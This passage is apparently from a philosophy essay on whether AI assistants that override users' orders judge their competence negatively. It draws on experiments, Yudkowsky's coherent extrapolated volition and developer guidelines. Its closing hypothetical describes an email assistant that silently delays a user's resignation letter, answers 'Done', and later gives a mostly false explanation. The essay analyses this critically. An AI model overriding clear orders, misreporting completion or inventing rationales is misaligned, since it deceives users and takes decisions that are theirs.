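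The workers felt threatened even though ChatGPT had no basis for doubting their competence. The pop-up asked the worker to upload the data, so in the story ChatGPT hadn't yet seen the work, and the best consultant in the firm could have received the same message. When participants imagined asking for help themselves, they still found ChatGPT's help more threatening than a colleague's. Harari and Amir suggest that the norms of give and take that make a colleague's help easier to accept don't apply to AI. Whatever the explanation, people can feel that help reflects badly on them when the helper has formed no opinion of them. So if Dana feels insulted, her assistant has a reason to treat her more carefully, but her feeling doesn't show that the assistant doubted her competence.

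Harari and Amir also describe research by Diebel and colleagues, who found that unrequested AI support can lower people's confidence in their own competence, particularly when the AI system displays a lot of knowledge. This could happen simply because people compare themselves with the system. A good amateur pianist may feel clumsy next to a professional, even one who admires her playing.

These results may not apply fully to Dana, because the workers in Harari and Amir's experiments only imagined the help, and ChatGPT didn't refuse to do anything they had asked. An assistant that actually kept a fund against its owner's orders would probably provoke a stronger reaction. The difference between offering an opinion and acting on it might also matter more in Dana's case.

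Onlookers draw conclusions about competence too. In their last experiment, Schroeder and colleagues told 210 people about two refugee families. An aid agency staff member had decided that food and shelter would help one family most and that cash would help the other most. Participants rated the family that received food and shelter as less mentally capable, at 4.58 on average compared with 5.13, although the experimenters had varied which family received which kind of help. This fits Cornell's view that an act can express a low opinion that nobody had in mind. It also shows how overruling Dana could lower her standing with her colleagues. The same effect could mislead anyone judging her case, because an onlooker who hears that an assistant overruled her may think less of her abilities and then assume that the assistant did too.

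### What a frequent link can support

Suppose that 80% of people who override someone do so because they doubt that person's competence. If Dana knew only that her broker had overridden her, she would be right to suspect that he doubted her competence. But this wouldn't prove that overriding someone implies doubting their competence, because the other 20% would be counterexamples.

Dana should also revise her suspicion when she learns more about the broker. Suppose that only 20% of brokers who doubt their client would phone her as soon as her plane landed, while 80% of the others would. If her broker phoned, the probability that he doubted her falls to

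(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5.

One phone call is enough to reduce a strong suspicion to an even chance, so evidence about what a particular helper knew and did should usually count for more than evidence about helpers in general. The experiments also don't provide a figure like 80%. Schroeder and colleagues found that restrictive help is associated with opinions of competence on average, which doesn't establish what proportion of helpers act on such opinions.

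### An experiment that would isolate idealization

Schroeder and colleagues measured beliefs about competence but didn't find out what the recipients would want on reflection. Bartling and colleagues specified what the stranger would want with better information but didn't measure beliefs about his competence. An experiment that did both could test more directly whether acting on a person's idealized preferences implies a negative judgment of their competence.

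The experimenters could look for people who order one investment, A, but would choose another, B, if they had the right facts. They should have people choose with and without those facts, since Ellis and Huang's participants conveyed their preferences better by choosing than by describing them. They would then pair each person with a helper who would choose a third investment, C, for himself. A helper who replaced A with B would be following the person's idealized preference, while one who replaced it with C would be following his own taste.

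The experimenters would randomly assign whether the person's mistake came from outdated information, a wrong calculation or a frightening time limit. Before deciding what to do, the helper would predict how many out of 100 people in the same position would choose well if they had the facts and a second chance, and would earn more for an accurate prediction. This would measure the belief that Quong's definition refers to, including his proviso about relevant information. Some helpers could send the person the facts, while others could only override the order or leave it alone. *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024) already studies how people intervene when the person they are deciding for lacks information, so part of this design has a precedent.

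If a helper predicted that 99 of the 100 would choose well, but couldn't send the facts and so replaced A with B, that would be a counterexample to the claim that acting on idealized preferences implies a negative judgment of competence. Some participants click carelessly, so the experimenters would need to find many such helpers. They could also show some helpers, chosen at random, that the person had done very well on a test of financial reasoning under pressure. If this made helpers less likely to override her when she had miscalculated or was afraid, but not when her information was outdated, doubt about her ability would be causing some substitutions but not others.

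Finally, the experimenters could tell each person what her helper had done, ask how insulted she felt, and ask her to guess what he had predicted about people in her position. Comparing her guess with his prediction would show how often people who feel insulted by a substitution are right about what the helper thought.

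## Applying the test to AI systems and extrapolated volition

Quong's definition depends on what motivated an act, and software may not have motives. If it has none, no AI system ever acts on a negative judgment, and any substitution by a program is a counterexample to the implication claim. That argument is too easy, because it would clear System 2, which held Dana's fund only because it assigned a high probability to faulty reasoning. It would also rule out the opposing view, since a system without motives can't hold her fund out of respect either.

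Someone who complains that a system treats her as stupid may be complaining about the people who built it, how it reached its decision, or how it dealt with her. We can investigate all of these without deciding whether software has a mind.

### Three places to look for the judgment

Suppose a brokerage's automated assistant delays every order to sell that arrives within an hour of a 5% fall in the market. The program checks only the timing and the size of the fall, and doesn't assess anyone's reasoning. But the employee who chose the rule may have done so because he thinks customers panic, in which case the negative judgment is his. Or he may have chosen it because the brokerage's prices lag behind the market after a sharp fall, so customers are ordering on old information. To find out which, we need the company's design documents, the results it counted as success, and the alternatives it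 rejected.

A system can also acquire a doubt that none of its designers had. Suppose another brokerage trains its assistant on past orders and rewards it when customers later say they are happy. Nobody at the company has thought about panic, but the assistant learns to hold orders that arrive at three in the morning in capital letters, because customers often regret them. When we say that this assistant doubts Dana's emotional control, we mean that signs of panic make it give her order less weight. We can test for this by removing the doubt or changing the evidence for it, as with Systems 1 and 2. This is easier with software than with a person, because we can run the same order hundreds of times and change one detail. But a single sign can have several explanations. Someone who orders at three in the morning may be frightened, or may live in another time zone and not have seen the news.

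The assistant's own explanation is weaker evidence. If Dana asks why it held her fund, it will write a plausible answer, but the process that produces that answer may have little to do with how it made the decision. We should treat the explanation as a hypothesis and test it.

We can work out what the act expressed from what Dana saw and what else could have explained it, without inside information from the company. If the delay came with a message telling her to take a deep breath, it expressed doubt that she could stay calm, even if the real reason was the slow prices. If the designers were worried about panic but the message said only that orders were taking longer than usual, the act misled her but expressed nothing insulting.

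For the implication claim, we should count a negative judgment if doubt about the person's ability affected the system's decision or was the designers' reason for the rule that produced it. We should record what the act expressed separately, as with human helpers. People who think only minds can make judgments will want to count only the designers' reasons, but they should then also stop saying that the system respects people.

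### One rule for everyone

The brokerage's employees might apply the delay to their own accounts and say that everybody panics. As with human helpers, this would leave the negative judgment in place but remove the arrogant comparison that Quong complained of, in which the paternalist sees failings in others but not in himself. That comparison makes sense only for the employees, since the program has no pension of its own to manage. Whether the employees exempt their own accounts is good evidence of what they think of their customers.

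Quong believes that treating everyone alike can make paternalism worse. The philosopher Steven Wall had argued that if a friend doesn't violate your autonomy by offering you $50 to visit a natural park, hoping you will come to appreciate it, then a state that subsidizes visits for the same reason doesn't either. Quong replied that the state shows disrespect by treating all its citizens, whatever their differences, as if they couldn't learn to appreciate valuable things without a payment. The friend's offer is easier to justify because the friend knows you. Quong also compared general paternalistic policies to imprisoning every member of a racial group because one unknown member has committed a crime.

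The comparison with prison is weak, because imprisoning innocent people violates their rights and stigmatizes the group, while a park subsidy does neither. Knowing more about someone can also make the insult worse. Suppose a stranger puts free park tickets through every door in your street because she thinks people in general neglect nature. You might find her eccentric. Most people would find it much more unpleasant to get a letter saying that she knows them and has noticed that they, in particular, have no feeling for nature, even though she would be acting on better information. A general measure also protects people's social standing, since your neighbours can't infer anything about you from a rule that applies to them as well.

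Quong is right that we often accept more from friends, but probably because of the friendship rather than the information they have. Friends take an interest in how we see ourselves, and we know them as well as they know us. A personal assistant may know us in as much detail as a friend does, without that relationship. Dana's assistant may have read years of her messages and bank statements, so when it singles her out, it is more like the writer of the second letter than like a friend or a government.

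*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) gives another reason to prefer general measures. People who all see the same warning label on sugary drinks can argue about whether it should be there. If an AI system steers each person differently, people have no shared experience to discuss, and it becomes harder to hold anyone to account.

General rules raise a difficulty for the implication claim. Suppose 1,000 of the brokerage's customers place sell orders during a crash, and 150 of them are panicking and would rather hold. Employees who know only this think there is a 15% chance that Dana is panicking. They don't believe she lacks emotional control, so they have made no negative judgment of her, even though they made the rule because they doubted some customers' abilities.

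But it is hard to call this acting on her idealized preference. If the assistant refused all 1,000 orders, it would override 850 people who would still want to sell after calm reflection. A short delay with a button to confirm the order is easier to defend, because each customer then decides for herself. To claim that Dana would want her order refused, the brokerage has to find out whether she is one of the 150, and concluding that she is would be a negative judgment of her. So a rule that takes less account of Dana is less insulting to her, but it is also harder to justify as following her idealized preference.

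### Coherent extrapolated volition, clause by clause

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies idealization to everyone at once. Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that a very powerful AI should work out what humanity would want under better conditions and act where those wishes agree. He meant this as a starting procedure, which could replace itself with whatever people turned out to prefer. He hoped it would produce a few background rules of life that people could learn and understand, without managing individual lives in detail. But it would still involve substitution, because a person's present decision would count for something but could be outweighed by a prediction that her future self would be horrified by it.

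His definition has several clauses, and they have different implications for people's competence.

The "knew more" clause implies a negative judgment only of people who would reject the missing fact. Fred's request for the wrong box implies nothing bad about him. But Yudkowsky also describes a more stubborn Fred, who refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, yet would still be indignant to find box A empty. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition muddled, meaning that it contradicts itself. Telling him where the diamond is wouldn't help, so a system that gave him box B would be correcting the way he handles evidence.

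Working out what a person would want if they "thought faster" may only make up for a lack of time. Someone who would find a better way to reach a banana after another week's thought may simply have had other things to do that week. But the clause also covers thinking smarter, as if with more neurons, and in that case the actual person would not reach the answer in any amount of time. Read literally, Quong's definition might count this as a lack of ability, but then every human being would lack rationality, and lacking it would no longer be a failing. The extrapolation should count as a negative judgment only where it corrects a mistake that the person would keep making on a question most people can handle.

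**"Were more the people we wished we were."** The Fred who plans to kill Steve believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. A system that models him without his hatred is applying his own standard. But this also assumes that hatred has taken over his judgment and that he has hidden this from himself, which casts doubt on his emotional control. Yudkowsky suggests that if people routinely modified their own minds, we would think of Fred's later regret over the killing much as we think of his regret at choosing the wrong box. The two regrets might be equally predictable, but only his regret about the box would come from a missing fact.

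This clause doesn't always involve such a doubt. Yudkowsky also imagines someone who can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City but would move to Australia if he were a nicer person. The example implies that he could be nicer, but not that he runs his life badly.

With the clause **"had grown up farther together,"** Yudkowsky asks the system to predict what people would become among others, rather than making their decisions alone in a padded cell, because he assumes their views develop through contact with others. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research that supports this assumption. For example, people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if they weren't sure what they wanted beforehand. Someone who would want different things after another twenty years among other people hasn't made a mistake today, so this clause doesn't require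 a negative judgment of their competence.

The difficulty is that people would develop differently in different company. Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to include social forces that make people nicer, and he would let it leave out others, such as trashy television. Leaving those out because people are easily led astray would imply doubt about people's judgment. Kanwal and Tran also point out that AI systems help form people's preferences. A powerful system that predicted what we would come to want might therefore help make its prediction true.

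The phrase "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" requires the system to determine whether Fred wants each desire to count before it works out what his desires imply. This doesn't require a low opinion of Fred. Nobody has asked him for authorization, though it may seem that he has given it, because the system uses only the desires he would allow it to use. Ulysses gave his crew an order, while this system would be predicting the order Fred would give. Such hypothetical consent can't give the system the final say.

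The clause is also circular, because the system needs an extrapolation method to work out which method people would want. The programmers have to choose that first method. Yudkowsky accepts that leaving decisions to humanity "is still a decision".

He does build in some protection. If people's extrapolated wishes are against having an AI act on them, the system should replace itself or shut down. This accounts for people who would resent the procedure even if they liked its results. He also considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it. The judge's approval would be an actual decision, but it wouldn't authorize anything on behalf of the billions of people who hadn't been asked.

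By contrast, the requirement that wishes cohere can deny people what they would want on reflection without implying that they are incompetent. Yudkowsky says that a strong, settled preference held by 10% of humanity might cancel a weak and muddled one held by 60%. The 60% have then lost something like a vote, and the system isn't acting on their idealized preferences.

### Yudkowsky's own motives

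Yudkowsky lists his reasons for the proposal, so we can check whether they include doubts about people's abilities. Many express doubts about the programmers. He calls programmers "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else, and he objects that other proposals for AI morality provide no way to recover if their designers chose the wrong principles. He also wants to leave room for moral growth and avoid giving people a reason to fight over the AI.

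Yudkowsky tests his approach, coherent extrapolated volition, by asking what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building such a system and were sincerely afraid of getting it wrong. He would tell them not to trust their present convictions and to include the whole world in the extrapolation, so he takes that advice himself. He is limiting the influence of his own values, which doesn't depend on a low opinion of anyone else.

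However, a worldwide vote would also restrain the programmers. Yudkowsky opposes direct voting because he thinks people's decisions don't match what they would want on reflection. He expects the system to move towards it once people know enough and are "smart enough, experienced enough, wise enough". Being smart and wise enough is at least partly a matter of ability, not just information. So CEV, as he defended it, rests partly on a negative judgment of nearly everyone, himself included. Someone else could defend it by appealing only to missing information and to the way people's values develop.

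He also thinks that a powerful AI should sometimes refuse an order that a friend should accept. Between friends, he would let Fred's informed disagreement settle the matter. But he sees little moral difference between shooting Fred and giving him a genie that warns him his wish is dangerous, then grants it after Fred tells it to stop its insolent backtalk.

A genie that refused Fred's wish might have a low opinion of him, because he heard the warning and didn't take it in. But it might refuse only because the wish would kill him. A helper may become less willing to carry out an order as the possible harm grows, no matter who gives the order.

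### What developers ask of current assistants

CEV is still a proposal, but people already give orders to AI assistants. In *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), Anthropic describes how it wants its Claude models to behave. Claude should consider the request itself, the goals behind it, standards the person may not think to mention, and the person's long-term wellbeing, but should let people decide matters within their own lives. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can say so, and should then try to fix it the user's way. An assistant that followed this guidance would tell Dana about the fund's lower charge and sell if she still wanted to.

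Anthropic also warns Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and tells it to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Anthropic does use idealized preferences to judge whether people rely on Claude too much. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it herself, but the situation is different if she has said she wants to improve. When someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about her having other support too. This adds to what she asked for rather than substituting something else, although the addition may come from a worry about how she is coping.

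This is good evidence of the designers' reasons, which are mostly respectful. The document describes users as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them. It is weaker evidence of how the models reach their decisions, since Anthropic says Claude's behaviour might not always match the document. We would still have to test a particular model to find out whether doubts about users' ability affect its decisions.

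Doing what people ask can also fail them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking for ones that could leave users with false beliefs, with value judgments that weren't really their own, or acting against their values. False beliefs were the most common problem, though severe examples occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The risks were greater when people discussed relationships or lifestyle. Some users asked Claude for the exact wording of romantic messages, over 50 or more exchanges, and appeared to send them unchanged. Others regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me".

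Among conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received more approval than average. A company that trains its models to win approval might therefore encourage the pattern. It could instead follow users' idealized preferences by training the models to hold back where users tend to have regrets. This needn't involve a low opinion of users. Sharma and colleagues allow that people may simply like to defer. But they also argue that an AI system may disempower users if it substitutes its own value judgments for theirs, even if the intent is good.

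*Positive Alignment* would let users decide how much guidance they get, from a system that simply follows instructions to one that supports their long-term development. The paper calls it consented guidance when a user authorizes a system to help her live up to her own goals, and technocratic imposition when someone else sets or enforces the goals. This distinction answers much of the complaint about respect, provided the user knows what she has agreed to, but it doesn't determine whether the system makes a negative judgment of her competence. She might choose a strict assistant because she has no willpower, in which case it would have to decide when her willpower was failing, or because she has no time to read the news, in which case it wouldn't.

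Such a system needs to know a person's deeper goals, and *Behavior Latticing* describes one way to infer them. Its system, Dawn, observed the computer use of 12 people for at least four days, inferred their motivations, and proposed actions it could take for them. Participants rated the actions based on these inferences as significantly better at addressing their underlying needs and no less immediately useful. The study was small, and participants were rating proposals, so the decisions remained theirs.

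The more a system infers about people's motives, the more chances it has to find fault with them. One of the paper's examples is someone who switches between three note-taking apps, spends an hour setting up keyboard shortcuts and abandons a half-written outline. The suggested conclusion is that this person gets more energy from setting up productivity systems than from using them, which casts doubt on how well they carry out their plans. Another example is a writer who prefers a certain program because it makes her feel like a serious academic. That inference is just as personal, but it doesn't suggest that she lacks any ability. So anyone judging such a system should check whether the motive it inferred includes a failing and, if so, whether that failing affected what the system did.

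Sunstein (2025) argues in *Brave New World?* that "choice engines", AI systems that help consumers choose, can preserve autonomy while helping people overcome inadequate information and behavioural biases. On Quong's definition, discounting someone's order because of a bias involves a negative judgment, but supplying missing information doesn't. Sunstein adds that choice engines might also take account of costs to other people. If an engine steered Dana only to spare others those costs, it wouldn't be acting paternalistically. It also wouldn't be acting on her idealized preference, unless she would want to be steered for that reason. Sunstein favours giving consumers a lot of freedom of choice because they care about different things. He warns that the engines may have biases of their own or serve people who want to exploit consumers.

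Koralus would rather have AI systems ask questions, as a good philosophy tutor does. Such a tutor makes sure students face the main questions about a subject but doesn't try to convert them to the tutor's own view. The aim is for the person to reach a judgment she would keep no matter which relevant questions she considered. Such a judgment is close to an idealized preference, except that she does the idealizing herself.

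Questions and information can still lead people astray. Koralus imagines a hurried customer of a food delivery service who would order fish and vegetables, and would choose the same after careful thought. Then a banner about the day's most popular dishes, which may be accurate, makes him afraid of missing out, and he orders something else. Koralus also accepts that a tutor's opinions influence which questions come up. But if Dana's assistant asked whether she still wanted to sell now that the fund would charge only 0.4%, she would still be free to say yes.

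### One exchange from start to verdict

In a hypothetical case, Lena has an assistant that manages her email. At nine on Friday evening, she sends it a message full of capital letters, telling it to send her resignation to her manager immediately. She hasn't opened an email from payroll saying she will receive a $6,000 bonus on Monday unless she has given notice by then. The assistant schedules the letter for Tuesday and answers, "Done." On Tuesday, Lena discovers the delay and asks why. The assistant says that Lena hadn't seen the message about her bonus.

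This is a substitution because Lena's order was clear and the assistant acted instead on an estimate that she would prefer to wait. It did so for her benefit, since its maker gained nothing. It also treated its estimate as better than her order, which is a comparative judgment. To conclude that it judged her competence negatively, we need evidence that it also doubted her abilities.

By its own account, the assistant corrected only a lack of information. That is plausible, because many people who knew about the bonus would wait until Tuesday to resign. But the capital letters suggest that it may also have been responding to her anger. We can test this by running the exchange 100 times in each of four versions. Suppose these are the results:

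| Payroll message | Tone of the order | Times the assistant delayed the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Unread | Angry | 92 |
| Unread | Calm | 15 |
| Read | Angry | 78 |
| Read | Calm | 2 |

Making the order angry adds 77 delays when Lena hasn't read the message and 76 when she has. Leaving the message unread adds only 13 or 14. The assistant would probably have delayed the letter even if Lena had known about the bonus, so its explanation is mostly wrong.

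The assistant might have doubted only her wording, taking the capital letters as a sign that she was venting and didn't mean the order literally. To test this, we take the version in which she has read the message and is angry, and add a sentence saying that she really does want the letter to go tonight. Suppose the assistant still delays it 74 times, but only 9 times if we instead add that she made the decision calmly a month ago. Then the assistant evidently delays the letter when it estimates that her anger is driving the decision, which is a doubt about her emotional control and so a negative judgment in Quong's sense.

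The assistant's designers may never have made that judgment. Suppose they instructed it to mention the consequences of an order and then carry it out, but also trained it on users' later ratings. Users who had calmed down were often grateful to assistants that had held back their angry emails, so the assistant could have learned to do this without anyone at the company intending it. Lena will probably conclude, correctly in this case, that it didn't trust her to make the decision.

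The assistant had no good reason not to consult her. She was at her keyboard, and a question would have taken a few seconds. Pausing before sending a letter she couldn't take back was reasonable, but only until she answered. By saying "Done", the assistant also prevented her from repeating the order.

The substitution involved a negative judgment of her competence, and it was also disrespectful. She may be glad of the $6,000, so the delay may have fitted her commitments, but the decision about when to resign was hers. She had never asked the assistant to hold back emails she wrote in anger.

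These findings don't depend on each other. If the assistant had delayed the letter about 90 times when the payroll message was unread, whatever Lena's tone, and almost never when she had read it, we would have found no negative judgment. Lena could still have complained that the assistant delayed her resignation without asking and told her it was done. She would have had no such complaint if it had told her about the bonus on Friday evening and asked whether to send the letter then or on Tuesday.
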